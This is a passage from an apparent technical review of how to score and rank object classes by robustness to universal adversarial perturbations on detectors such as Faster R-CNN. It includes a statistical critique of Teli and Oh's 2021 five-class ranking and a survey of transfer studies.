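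Retention still depends on the threshold θ, so it is better to report it for several values of θ. It also doesn't distinguish between objects that vanished, changed class or got a misplaced box. A ranking of how easy classes are to hide should count only the objects that vanished.

The precision of the retention estimate depends on the number of images as well as the number of objects. With one stop sign in each of 500 images and a retention of 0.3, the margin of error is about four percentage points. With five people per image, 500 images contain 2,500 people. If they disappear independently, the margin falls to about two points, but if people in the same image always disappear together, it remains at four. An evaluator can account for this by resampling whole images instead of single objects when estimating the error.

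### Drops in average precision

Benchmarks usually report average precision instead of retention. The drop for a single class can be absolute or relative:

absolute drop = AP_clean − AP_attacked

relative drop = 1 − AP_attacked / AP_clean

Absolute and relative drops in AP can rank classes differently. If AP falls from 0.60 to 0.30 for people and from 0.30 to 0.10 for traffic lights, people have the larger absolute drop (0.30 against 0.20), but traffic lights have the larger relative drop (67% against 50%). An absolute drop can't exceed the clean AP, so a class that the detector already handles badly can't lose much. Relative drops can become erratic when clean AP is close to zero.

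Nazeri and colleagues report a "robustness score", which is attacked AP divided by clean AP, or one minus the relative drop. Their results on two datasets show how much the choice between absolute and relative drop matters. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 10. This attack computes a separate perturbation for each image in many small steps. In one setting, the AP of the transformer-based detector DETR-R50 fell from 0.420 to 0.095 on COCO and from 0.378 to 0.044 on KITTI. The absolute drops were almost equal, at 0.325 and 0.334, but the detector kept 23% of its AP on COCO and only 12% on KITTI.

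A third option, given enough classes, is to adapt "effective robustness", which Nguyen and colleagues describe and which was originally proposed for image classifiers facing natural changes in their data. It measures how far a model lies above or below a fitted curve that predicts performance under difficult conditions from clean performance. An evaluator could do the same with COCO's 80 classes in place of models. A class well below the curve would be weaker under attack than its clean AP predicts. Five classes would be too few to fit a reliable curve.

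Wu and colleagues argue that mAP should not be used to judge attacks at all, for three reasons. First, it doesn't distinguish between opposite failures, since an attack that removes every box and one that fills the image with false boxes can both bring it to about zero. Second, it ignores confidence. If the detector reports a nonexistent dog, mAP can be zero at either 60% or 99% confidence, although the attacker would prefer 99%. Third, it measures the total error in their equation rather than the attack's share.

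All three objections apply to the AP of a single class. Subtracting clean AP partly answers the third but not the first two. If the AP for stop signs falls to zero, an evaluator can't tell whether the detector missed the signs or reported stop signs everywhere.

Wu and colleagues propose three measures instead:

- **Mean confidence variation** is the average change in the confidence of all candidate boxes from one step of the attack to the next. They measure it before the function that squeezes confidence into the range from 0 to 1.
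- **Number of boxes** is the number left after non-maximum suppression.
- **Relative box variation** is the share of the current boxes that were already in the same position at the previous step. For a finished perturbation, the comparison is with the clean image.

They designed these measures mainly to follow an attack while it runs. When the false boxes shift from step to step but never match a real object, mAP stays at zero and doesn't reflect the instability. Using the new measures, they found that gradually reducing the step size produced a stronger pattern. They computed a universal perturbation with a budget of 8 on one map of the CARLA driving simulator and tested it on seven. It produced an average of 346 boxes per image on the original map and between 25 and 100 on the others. An older method, TOG, produced fewer than four boxes per image on every map.

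The measures work better for attacks that create false detections than for attacks that hide objects. Suppose a perturbation hides nine of ten objects and leaves the tenth box unchanged. The remaining box was also in the clean image, so the relative box variation is 100%, which Wu and colleagues associate with a failed attack. Retention, which divides by the number of clean detections, would be 10%. If the perturbation hides all ten objects, the relative box variation is undefined.

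Wu and colleagues give no results by class, but their idea of measuring confidence directly would work well for comparing classes. For each object in the clean baseline, an evaluator could record the confidence before and after the attack, then average the drop by class. This would reveal if every confidence in a class fell from 0.95 to 0.72, which retention at a threshold of 0.7 would miss. The average should cover only boxes on objects of that class, because a detector may produce thousands of candidates per image, most of them on background.

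### The smallest sufficient budget

Another way to compare classes is to fix the damage and ask how much perturbation it takes. If *R*_c(ε) is the retention of class *c* at budget ε, the budget needed to hide a share *q* of its objects is

ε*_c = the smallest ε for which *R*_c(ε) ≤ 1 − *q*

Suppose retention at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 is 85%, 60% and 35% for people, and 70%, 45% and 30% for stop signs. An attacker can hide half the stop signs with a budget between 4 and 8, but needs between 8 and 16 to hide half the people. These budgets are easier to interpret than a difference in retention at one arbitrary budget. Teli and Oh came close to this approach by tracking their blind degrees as the budget grew.

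Two classes could rank differently at *q* = 50% and *q* = 90%, because as the budget grows, one may lose half its objects quickly and the rest slowly, while another loses few at first and then many. The evaluator should compute a new perturbation for each budget, since scaling down a pattern made for a budget of 16 may not give the best pattern for 4. The result is still an upper limit on the budget needed, because a better attack might hide the same share with less. If a class never reaches the target, the evaluator should report "more than 16".

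### False detections by class

None of the scores for hidden objects records what the perturbation makes the detector invent. Nguyen and colleagues list the false positive rate, the number of false detections divided by the sum of false detections and true negatives. This works for a classifier, but in a detector a true negative is a place where there is no object and the detector reports none, and there is no natural way to count such places. A more practical score is the number of added false detections per image:

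*F*_c = (false detections of class *c* in perturbed images − the same number in clean images) / *N*

This calculation should include images that contain no object of the class, because a falsely detected stop sign matters most where there is no real one. It can also help identify inflated retention figures. If a perturbation covers an image with hundreds of boxes, as Wu and colleagues' pattern did, one box may land on a real object by chance, and the object will be counted as still detected. A class with high retention and a large increase in false detections should therefore be checked for these chance matches.

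### What recent benchmarks report

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) introduces DetecBench, the largest recent benchmark of detectors. It covers 61 detectors and 4,087 evaluations on two datasets. Its main score for attacks, the "reliability measure", is the lower of a detector's mAP values under PGD and a similar attack called BIM. This score takes the worst case over attacks but still averages over classes.

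DetecBench gives separate mAP values for small, medium and large objects on COCO, and for three IoU thresholds on PASCAL VOC, but its main results contain no figures by class. The division by size could still help explain class differences, because a class with many small objects may be affected more for that reason alone.

Nazeri and colleagues report AP, average recall and their robustness score for four transformer-based detectors. They give these metrics only for whole datasets, although KITTI's nine classes would have fitted in one table. Neither benchmark tests universal perturbations, so results by class would still have described image-specific attacks.

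Of the four earlier evaluations that Nguyen and colleagues list, three use mAP. The fourth tests patches on road signs, a narrow group of objects, and reports the attack success rate and the share of missed objects. Nguyen and colleagues note that studies differ in their detectors, datasets and metrics, and in whether they attack all classes or chosen ones, so it is hard to compare classes using published results.

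Per-class results are missing mostly because papers don't report them. The software that calculates mAP on COCO already computes an AP for each of the 80 classes. For a single attack, a table of 61 detectors and 80 classes would have 4,880 entries, which is too many to print in a paper but would fit in a small supplementary file. Retention would take more work because it requires matching detections from before and after the attack.

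### Summarising the spread

Once each class has a score, it helps to summarize the spread in one or two numbers. The simplest is the score of the **worst class**. The **range** is the best score minus the worst. The **standard deviation divided by the mean** uses all the classes and measures their spread relative to the average.

Suppose five classes have retentions of 70%, 50%, 40%, 40% and 20%. The worst class retains 20%, the range is 50 points, and the standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.37. If a stronger attack halves every retention, the range shrinks to 25 points, which makes the detector look fairer even though the worst class falls to 10%. The standard deviation divided by the mean stays at 0.37.

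The standard deviation divided by the mean depends on whether the evaluator reports the share of objects retained or the share hidden. For the share hidden, the same two attacks give 0.29 and 0.10, so the stronger attack now appears much more even. The range does not change. Anyone who reports this measure should therefore say which share it describes.

Studies of image classifiers already report such summaries. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) list the average accuracy, worst-class accuracy and normalised standard deviation for each training method they compare. These measures can rank methods differently. In their tests of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD attack, CFA had a better worst-class accuracy than FRL (33.3% against 31.7%) but also a larger normalised standard deviation (0.258 against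 0.248). The table gives no normalised standard deviation for their ordinarily trained network because it scored zero in every class under the same attack, making the mean zero.

For CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues use the worst 10% of classes instead of the single worst class. This would also make sense for COCO, because the highest and lowest scores among many classes are partly due to chance. If all 80 classes had a true retention of 50% and the evaluator tested 50 objects in each, chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 34 points between the highest and lowest measured retention.

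### Certified scores for each class

All the scores so far depend on a particular attack, and a stronger one might lower them. A certified score works from the other direction by giving a size of perturbation below which no attack can succeed. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, calculate one for each class of an image classifier, using an existing method called the GREAT Score. For an image *x* with true class *y*, the local score is

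*g*(*x*) = √(π/2) × max(*p*_y − *p*_other, 0)

where *p*_y is the network's output for the true class, scaled between 0 and 1, and *p*_other is its highest output for any other class. If the network gives "cat" 0.80 and "dog" 0.15 for a picture of a cat, the score is 1.25 × 0.65, or 0.81. If it prefers "dog", the score is zero. The result is a lower bound on the Euclidean length of any perturbation that could change the prediction. The GREAT Score averages this over images from a generative model that imitates the real data. Shah and colleagues average it separately within each class.

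They then summarise the class scores in four ways. The first two are the worst class's score and the range of scores. The third is the Gini coefficient, a measure from economics, which is the average difference between all pairs of classes divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when all classes score equally and approaches 1 when one class has nearly all of the total score. The fourth is the mean minus a penalty proportional to the range.

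One study tested 17 networks on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, all trained to resist attacks. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the CIFAR-10 networks, and "dog" was the weakest in the other four. Two of the ImageNet networks had a class with a certified score of 0.000, although their overall scores were 0.28 and 0.36.

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust networks tend to treat classes less equally. Judging by their tables, this seems to result from measuring inequality with the range. On CIFAR-10, the network they describe as the fairest has a range of 0.11, but its overall score is only 0.105 and its weakest class scores 0.047. The network with the highest overall score, 0.526, has a range of 0.32, and its weakest class scores 0.335. Its Gini coefficient is 0.105, against 0.194 for the "fairest" network, so its classes are more equal relative to the average. Among the five ImageNet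 networks, the most robust one likewise has the largest range and the smallest Gini coefficient. A detector study that reported only the range could reach a similar conclusion for the same reason.

A "certified" class score is an average of guarantees for single images, so a class with a good score can contain images with no guarantee. The score is also an estimate from a sample. With 1,000 images in each of ten classes, Shah and colleagues calculate that every class score is within 0.069 of its true value with 95% probability. The margin for the range is twice that, about 0.14, which is larger than the range of their "fairest" network.

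A certificate of this kind would be useful for universal perturbations because it covers every perturbation up to a certain size, including universal ones. It would also remove the worry that a class looks robust only because the attack was badly balanced. However, Shah and colleagues test only classifiers, and several parts of the method would have to change for detectors.

The most basic change is to the margin. A classifier gives one answer per image, but a detector can still detect a stop sign through any of several overlapping boxes, as long as non-maximum suppression keeps a correct one. A certificate would have to limit how far a perturbation can move both the confidences and the boxes. The factor √(π/2) comes from a proof about classifiers, so a version for detectors would need its own proof.

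A detector test would also need labelled scenes. A generator that produces a picture of a cat also supplies the label, but testing a detector requires the class and position of every object in a realistic street scene. Annotated photographs could replace generated ones, but the error margins are valid only for independent samples, and five people in the same photograph are not independent. Rare classes would have wide margins in any case. With 80 classes and 100 independent samples of the rarest one, the same formula gives a margin of 0.25 for that class, on a scale with a maximum of 1.25.

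That upper end is the hardest limit to get around, because the GF-Score can never certify a Euclidean length above 1.25, however confident the network is. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of 800,000 values by 10/255 produces a perturbation with a length of about 35. Even a perfect score for stop signs would therefore give no guarantee against a full-image pattern at the budget Teli and Oh used. The range, the Gini coefficient and the worst-class score don't depend on the certificate, and an evaluator can already apply them to retention.

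## Ranking the classes and judging the 2021 ranking

Even if the detector is equally robust on all classes, sorting them by score will put some class last by chance. A published ranking is useful only if repeating the test with other photographs and a newly computed perturbation would give roughly the same order, and showing that takes a lot of data.

### How many objects it takes to separate two classes

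Suppose an evaluator tests 100 stop signs and 100 traffic lights, each in its own image, and finds a retention of 0.30 for the stop signs and 0.38 for the traffic lights. The difference is 0.08. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 0.067

The 95% interval for the difference in retention extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about −0.05 to 0.21. Traffic lights could be much harder to hide than stop signs, or slightly easier. Even if the true retentions were 0.30 and 0.38, a new sample of the same size would reverse the order about 12% of the time.

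To plan a larger test, the evaluator can ask how many objects would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference (a "power" of 80%). The number needed in each class is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 0.08² ≈ 550

where 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the requirement, so separating 0.30 from 0.34 takes about 2,100 objects per class, more than the 1,734 stop-sign samples in COCO's training set.

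Five classes form ten pairs. Even if all five classes were equally robust, testing every pair at the 95% level would find a false difference in at least one pair more than a quarter of the time. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error rate by ten, which raises the number of objects needed in the example from 550 to about 930.

Classes that the data can't separate should share a rank. Two classes should count as tied if the 95% interval for the difference between them includes zero. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is simpler, but it can miss real differences. In the example, with 400 objects in each class, the separate intervals overlap, running from 0.255 to 0.345 and from 0.332 to 0.428, yet the interval for the difference runs from 0.015 to 0.145, which excludes zero. The ranking should also list which pairs are separated, because ties don't always form neat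 groups. Cars may tie with traffic lights, and traffic lights with trucks, while cars are clearly more robust than trucks.

If objects in the same image tend to disappear together, the evaluator needs to test more objects. With *m* objects of a class in each image and a correlation of *r* between the outcomes of any two of them, the number needed is multiplied by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five people per image and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is three, so the evaluator needs 1,650 people in 330 images instead of 550 people.

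Resampling whole images avoids having to estimate that correlation. The evaluator draws images at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates every class's retention and ranks the classes again. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how often each class takes each place. Reporting that stop signs came last in 60% of the resamples, for example, would be much more informative than reporting only that they came last.

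### Computing more than one perturbation

Resampling images doesn't show how much the results would change with another perturbation. Suppose that separately computed perturbations for the same class give retentions with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the evaluator computes one perturbation for each of two classes, this variation adds a standard error of about 0.085 to the difference between them. That is larger than the difference in the example, and testing more images won't reduce it. Computing five perturbations for each class would reduce it to 0.038.

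The figure of 0.06 is invented, but some evidence suggests that the variation can be large. *Towards cross-task universal perturbation against black-box object detectors in autonomous driving* trained networks to generate universal perturbations against image classifiers, then applied the perturbations to detectors. One series of experiments attacked the classifier VGG16 with a budget of 20 and changed only the number of ImageNet classes used to train the generator. With 100, 200 and 500 classes, the perturbations lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 26.9, 13.4 and 25.3 points respectively.

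There is no obvious reason why 200 classes should produce a pattern half as strong as 100 or 500 do. The dip is probably due to chance in training the generator, although the researchers did not repeat the runs to check. These figures are averages over COCO's 80 classes. But if a pattern's strength can vary by a factor of two, a class in a class-specific ranking may look robust only because its pattern turned out badly.

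The repeated computations also have to produce different patterns. The same researchers tried a second generator, a recursive U-Net, and trained it six times, each time on a different number of ImageNet classes. For a given classifier and way of applying the pattern, all six resulting patterns lowered YOLOv3's mAP by the same amount, to the nearest tenth of a point. The researchers suspect the generator's architecture is responsible. If the six patterns were nearly identical, testing all of them would be little better than testing one.

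A pattern's effect can also depend on how it is fitted to images of different sizes. The researchers either stretched a small pattern to the size of the photograph or tiled it. With one pattern, Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC fell by 28.0 points when they stretched it and by 42.9 when they tiled it. In one example picture, the detector missed a bird under a stretched pattern and labelled it a person under a tiled one. Teli and Oh don't explain how they fitted their patterns to COCO photographs, which also vary in size.

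A reliable ranking therefore needs new test images, several perturbations for each class, several perturbation budgets, and intervals for the differences between classes. If the claim is about stop signs in general and not about one trained model, the ranking also needs several detectors.

### How Teli and Oh ranked five classes

Teli and Oh tested one detector, a version of Faster R-CNN that uses ResNet-50 to extract features and a feature pyramid network (FPN) to combine them at several scales. They chose a model already trained on COCO because of its high mAP. They kept five of the eight road-related classes on their list: person, car, truck, stop sign and traffic light. They left out bicycles, buses and motorcycles because they wanted only the two most common kinds of vehicle.

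They then computed a class-specific perturbation for each of the five with their modified U-DOS method, using up to 500 images, 250 epochs (passes over the images), a per-pixel limit of 10 and a confidence threshold of 0.7. They chose these values after pilot experiments but don't report the results.

They recorded the image-level and instance-level blind degrees as the number of epochs increased, and again as the norm, or size, of the perturbation increased. Two scores and two ways of strengthening the attack gave four rankings, where 1 is the most resilient class:

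| Class | Epochs, image-level | Epochs, instance-level | Norm, image-level | Norm, instance-level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Traffic light | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Truck | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stop sign | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The headline order follows the two rankings by norm: person, car, traffic light, truck, stop sign. People come first in all four rankings. Stop signs come last in the headline order but second in the image-level ranking by epochs.

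Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If *d* is the difference between a class's two ranks and *n* is the number of classes, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In the two image-level rankings, cars, traffic lights and trucks each differ by one place and stop signs by three. The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/120, or only 0.4. In the two instance-level rankings, trucks and stop signs swap places, so the correlation is 0.9.

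With only five classes, even unrelated rankings often look similar. Of the 120 possible orders, 31 have a correlation of at least 0.4 with any given order, so a random order would agree at least as well as the two image-level rankings do about 26% of the time. Only five orders, or about 4%, reach 0.9.

The low figure comes from stop signs alone. Without them, all four rankings have the same order: person, car, traffic light, truck. Without people, the image-level correlation drops from 0.4 to −0.2, so the little agreement there was came from people ranking first. The data support the order of the other four classes more than they support the claim that stop signs are the weakest.

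However, the four matching rankings are not independent confirmations, because they share one detector and, apparently, one perturbation per class. If the perturbation for trucks happened to be strong, trucks would probably rank low in every column. Both scores also tend to favour classes with many objects per image, which may raise the rank of people and cars.

### What the results leave open

Teli and Oh show their results as curves, without a table of values or uncertainty intervals, so it is difficult to tell which classes clearly differ. They also don't explain how they ranked the classes from the curves. They may have compared the curves' final points, averages or overall appearance, which can give different rankings if two curves cross.

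The number of images roughly limits how small a difference between classes the study could have detected. If each class has 500 images and the image-level blind degrees are close to 0.5, two classes have to differ by about 0.06 before the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. Smaller gaps should count as ties. This threshold doesn't account for variation between perturbations or the apparent lack of a separate test set.

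Teli and Oh write that "a single universal perturbation" made the detector fail in most images for every category except person, at a norm too small for humans to notice. This wording is confusing because their method computes a separate perturbation for each category. They probably mean that, for four of the five classes, the perturbation computed for that class was enough to hide most of its examples. Read literally, the sentence says that one shared perturbation hid four classes at once, but the rest of the paper describes no such experiment. They also report no test of whether people could see the perturbations.

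That sentence is still the closest the text comes to giving a measured gap. It implies that the image-level blind degree fell below 0.5 for four classes but stayed higher for people. If so, the gap between people and the other classes may be too large for sampling error to explain. The text gives no similar clue about the order of cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs.

### Ranking by norm or by epochs

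Teli and Oh prefer the rankings by norm because the norm determines how visible the perturbation is. This reason seems sound, if incomplete. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed must keep the norm small, while more epochs only take more computing time, and the attacker computes the pattern once. Whether stop signs disappear after 50 epochs or 200 makes no difference to a car that later receives the finished pattern.

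The number of epochs also isn't a fair measure of effort. U-DOS sums confidences, so an image with ten people can add almost ten to the total, while an image with one stop sign adds about one. Since the step size is the same for both, the pattern for people may grow faster. After the same number of epochs, the stop-sign pattern would then be fainter and hide fewer objects, so stop signs would look resilient when classes are compared by epochs but vulnerable when they are compared by norm.

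The image-level rankings fit this explanation, but the paper doesn't give each pattern's norm after each epoch, so readers can't check it.

The preference for norm is also problematic, partly because the text doesn't make clear what "norm" means in the rankings. It could be the largest change to any pixel, which the method limits to 10, or the average change, which the method penalises. Two patterns with the same largest change can differ greatly in visibility if one changes every pixel and the other only a few. Jacob and colleagues instead measure visibility by the mean absolute change, although this doesn't account for whether the changes are on a plain sky or a busy hedge.

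A fair ranking by norm also requires the algorithm to make good use of the budget for every class. If the computation for one class stops too early, its objects survive because the pattern is unfinished. At a fixed budget, the evaluator should add epochs for each class until its curve by epochs flattens, and only then compare the classes. The rankings by epochs would have been better used for this check than presented next to the rankings by norm as if both measured the same thing.

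### The closest thing to a replication

No one seems to have repeated the ranking on another detector or on a driving dataset, though Teli and Oh suggest testing other vehicle datasets and algorithms. Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) published the closest experiment in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*. They attacked detectors for cars and pedestrians on two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes.

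Their detector takes four consecutive video frames and finds the objects in the last one. They trained one version to find only cars and another to find cars and pedestrians, and computed universal perturbations against each with an adapted form of PGD. Their first attempt, which simply increased the detector's error, mostly made it report objects that weren't there. To hide objects, they had to steer the detector towards an empty output instead. The table shows AP for the car-only detectors and mAP for the others, in percent:

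| Dataset and classes | Clean | Budget 5 | Budget 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KITTI, cars only | 74.8 | 34.7 | 2.1 |
| KITTI, cars and pedestrians | 50.9 | 34.5 | 4.4 |
| nuScenes, cars only | 73.2 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| nuScenes, cars and pedestrians | 27.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

At a budget of 10, so little AP is left that no ranking could be reliable. A budget of 5 leaves more room for a gap between the classes on KITTI, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues give only the mean of the two classes under attack. Before the attack, the AP was 73.2 for cars and 28.7 for pedestrians. Afterwards the mean was 34.5, so the two APs add up to 69.0. AP for cars could therefore be anywhere from 40.3, a loss of 45%, if pedestrians lost nothing, to 69.0, a loss of 6%, if AP for pedestrians fell to zero. Either class could have lost the larger share of its AP, so the published mean neither supports nor contradicts the finding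 that people are harder to hide than cars.

By the same arithmetic, cars were harder to hide from the two-class detector than from the car-only detector on KITTI, but easier on nuScenes. On KITTI, the two-class detector kept at least 55% of its clean AP for cars at a budget of 5 (assuming that the attack didn't improve its score for pedestrians), while the car-only detector kept 46%. On nuScenes, the two-class detector kept at most about 5%, while the car-only detector kept 12%.

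Each detector had its own perturbation, and chance may explain part of the variation. The two-class detector on nuScenes was also much weaker to begin with. But the basic architecture, the class and the budget were the same throughout, and the share of AP that cars kept still ranged from 5% or less to more than half. A ranking from one model trained on COCO is therefore unlikely to describe cars on every road dataset.

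### Whether the order would transfer

"Transfer" can refer to two tests. In the first, the evaluator computes a perturbation on one detector and applies it to another. In the second, the evaluator computes new perturbations for the other detector and checks whether the class ranking stays the same. Nearly all published work on transfer uses the first test.

An attack can transfer well while the order of the classes changes completely. In this invented example, a pattern computed on detector A hides the following shares of each class:

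| Class | Hidden on A (%) | Hidden on B (%) | Hidden on C (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop sign | 80 | 50 | 35 |
| Traffic light | 70 | 45 | 40 |
| Person | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Mean | 63 | 42 | 42 |

The order of the classes is the same in B as in A but reversed in C. Looking only at the means would miss this difference and suggest that the attack transfers equally well to B and C.

Conversely, a pattern computed on A might have no effect on a very different detector, D, while a pattern computed on D itself hides stop signs more easily than it hides people, just as on A. Poor transfer of an attack therefore doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong.

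A class-level transfer rate would make the first test more useful. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, define a transfer rate as the attack's success on the new model relative to its success on the original one. They placed patches on simulated roadside advertisements and measured rates between 73% and 91% across three driving models that combine images with language. These models recommend driving actions, and the study doesn't rank object classes, but the same ratio could be calculated for each class of a detector. In the example, the rates are 63%, 64% and 75% for B, and 44%, 57% and 125% for C. If the rates are equal across classes, the order of the classes stays the same. The more the rates vary, the more likely the order is to change.

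The best evidence that full-image universal perturbations transfer to detectors comes from mAP scores. The strongest patterns in *Towards cross-task universal perturbation against black-box object detectors in autonomous driving* lowered YOLOv3's mAP on COCO from 40.9% to 10.0% and Faster R-CNN's on PASCAL VOC from 69.5% to 24.1%. The paper includes a few example pictures of objects the detectors missed or mislabelled, but no scores by class. Each detector was also tested on a different dataset, so even class scores would have mixed the effects of the detector and the images.

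*Phantom Sponges* computed a pattern on driving photographs from BDD and tested it on video clips from another driving dataset, LISA, using the same detector, YOLOv5. The pattern still slowed the detector, raising the average time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds. But the same kind of pattern did not slow two other versions of YOLO, so in this case changing the images mattered less than changing the detector. These tests measured processing time, and it is unclear whether a pattern's ability to hide particular classes would transfer in the same way.

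Studies of adversarial patches compare more detectors, but mostly for a single class, pedestrians. *AdvSerial (2026)* reports that patches transferred well within the YOLO family, with an 87% success rate from YOLOv5 to YOLOv2. Patches transferred from YOLO detectors to Faster R-CNN succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time. Patches computed on D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, succeeded on YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, while those computed on YOLO detectors succeeded on D-DETR 16% to 62% of the time.

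*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models (2026)* reaches a conclusion more favorable to attackers. Its patches transferred strongly between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions. The two studies used different patch designs, so both results may be correct. If they are, the attack's design matters as much as the difference between the detectors, and researchers can't assume that a transfer rate found with one attack holds for another.

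An attack's success rate against a single class can also depend heavily on the images. *Thermal Topology Collapse (2026)* describes a universal patch for hiding pedestrians from infrared cameras. The researchers computed one patch for each detector on the FLIR dataset and used it unchanged on four other datasets. Against YOLOv3, the success rate was 62% on FLIR, 77% on MFNet and 34% on M3FD, which has more varied weather and recording conditions. On M3FD, the rate also varied between detectors, from 18% for RetinaNet to 76% for Mask R-CNN.

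If other classes vary as much as pedestrians do, but don't rise and fall with them, a ten-point gap between classes on one dataset could easily disappear or reverse on another. This is only a reason for doubt, because infrared patches are very different from faint patterns on ordinary photographs. All classes may also rise and fall together, which would make their order much more stable than their scores.

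*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks (2026)* found that perturbations transferred between models with similar architectures, even when one model detected objects and the other divided the image into regions. But their "fine-grained impact varies significantly across models", which shows that two models can both fail under the same perturbation and still make different mistakes. The finding concerns perturbations in general, not just universal ones, and doesn't include a ranking of classes.

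Together, these studies make it unlikely that the full 2021 order would hold for every detector. None of them compares people with other classes under a universal perturbation, so they don't count against the narrower finding that people were the hardest of the five classes to hide. That finding seems the most likely to hold on a second detector, because people came first in all four rankings and there is some indication of a sizeable gap. I expect the order of the other classes to change.

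### What a second study would take

Two detectors and five classes are hardly enough to test whether a ranking generalises. With five classes, the two rankings would have to be identical or differ by one swap of neighbours for chance to be an unlikely explanation, because only five of the 120 possible orders have a correlation of 0.9 or more. With ten classes, a correlation of about 0.56 would be enough, and with all 80 COCO classes, about 0.19. Adding bicycles, buses and motorcycles would therefore improve the test and cover more of the objects found on roads.

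The amount of computation is manageable. A study with two detectors, two datasets, five classes, three budgets and five perturbations for each combination would need 300 perturbations. With Teli and Oh's settings, each one requires up to 125,000 image updates. At an assumed ten updates per second, that takes up to about three and a half hours per perturbation. All 300 would take up to 43 days on one graphics card, or less than a week on eight. Finding enough rare objects may be harder. The study would need at least 550 independent stop signs for testing, or 930 to compare every pair of the five classes, and none could come from the images used to compute the perturbations.

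## Finding out why some classes are easier to hide

Teli and Oh left the reasons for their ranking to future research, and no one seems to have tested possible explanations on a detector since. Several are plausible. People are by far the most common class in the training data, some classes tend to be larger in the image, the detector may be more confident about some classes than others, and the pattern may contain features that affect classes unequally. These causes often occur together, so one may seem to explain the ranking when another is responsible.

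### Training frequency

Each labelled person in the training data is another opportunity to correct the detector's errors on people. A common class also appears in more poses, sizes and lighting conditions, so the detector can learn to recognize it from many different cues. The detector may rely on only a few cues for a rare class, and a faint pattern can disturb them. If so, people should be the hardest class to hide and stop signs the easiest.

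Teli and Oh's table of COCO counts fits this prediction. The table calls the counts "training samples" and the text calls them "instances", which would normally mean objects. They must be counts of images, because COCO's annotation files for the same training set list far more objects:

| Class | Training images | Labelled objects (approx.) | Objects per image | Headline rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
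| Person | 64,115 | 257,000 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Car | 12,251 | 43,500 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Truck | 6,127 | 9,970 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Traffic light | 4,139 | 12,800 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Stop sign | 1,734 | 1,980 | 1.1 | 5 |

Sorting the classes by number of images gives the headline order with trucks and traffic lights swapped, a rank correlation of 0.9. But with only five classes, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in twelve (exact two-sided p ≈ 0.08). The correlation is lower for the rankings by epochs, at 0.3 for the image-level score and 0.7 for the instance-level score.

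The number of objects per image fits even better, because it ranks the classes in exactly the headline order. This is worrying, since both of Teli and Oh's scores rise with this number. Suppose every object, whatever its class, has a 0.17 probability of still being detected after the perturbation, independently of the others. If every image contained the average number of objects for its class, the image-level blind degree would be 0.53 for people, 0.49 for cars, 0.44 for traffic lights, 0.26 for trucks and 0.19 for stop signs. These values match the headline order and also fit Teli and Oh's remark that the detector failed in most images for every class except person.

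The averages in the table cover the whole training set, and the images that Teli and Oh selected may differ. The classes may differ in robustness as well as in number. But based on the published scores, much of the ranking could still come from counting. Any test of the other explanations should first replace the blind degrees with retention.

Experiments on classifiers show that a class's frequency in the training data can have a large effect of its own. In *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) used a balanced test set and a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 50 times as many training images as the rarest. They used adversarial training, which trains a network on images perturbed to cause errors, and then attacked the network with image-specific perturbations at a budget of 8. A ResNet trained with the basic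 method classified 26.3% of all attacked images correctly, but only 13.2% of those from the eight rarest classes. This implies about 79% accuracy on the two most common classes, a gap of 65 points.

Part of that gap would exist even if all classes were equally common. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy by class for a network trained on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-10. Under a similar attack, the network correctly classified 68% of aeroplanes and cars on average, and 48% of the other eight classes. Aeroplanes and cars are normally the common classes in the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. If they were in the unbalanced study too, the gap was about 19 points with balanced training data and 65 with unbalanced data. This comparison is rough because the two studies trained their networks differently, but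 it suggests that frequency accounted for most of the gap.

Zhao and colleagues found that attacked images from rare classes were often misclassified as common classes. Many detectors consider thousands of candidate boxes, and the most common "class" among these is background. An attack may therefore make detectors mistake objects from rare classes for background more easily than objects from common classes. No one appears to have tested this.

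Class frequency is unlikely to be the only cause, even in unbalanced data. Zhao and colleagues write that some rare classes "may be clearly separable" while more common ones remain vulnerable because they resemble other classes. Their method starts from this assumption and they don't measure it, but the balanced datasets provide some evidence for it.

### Resemblance to other classes

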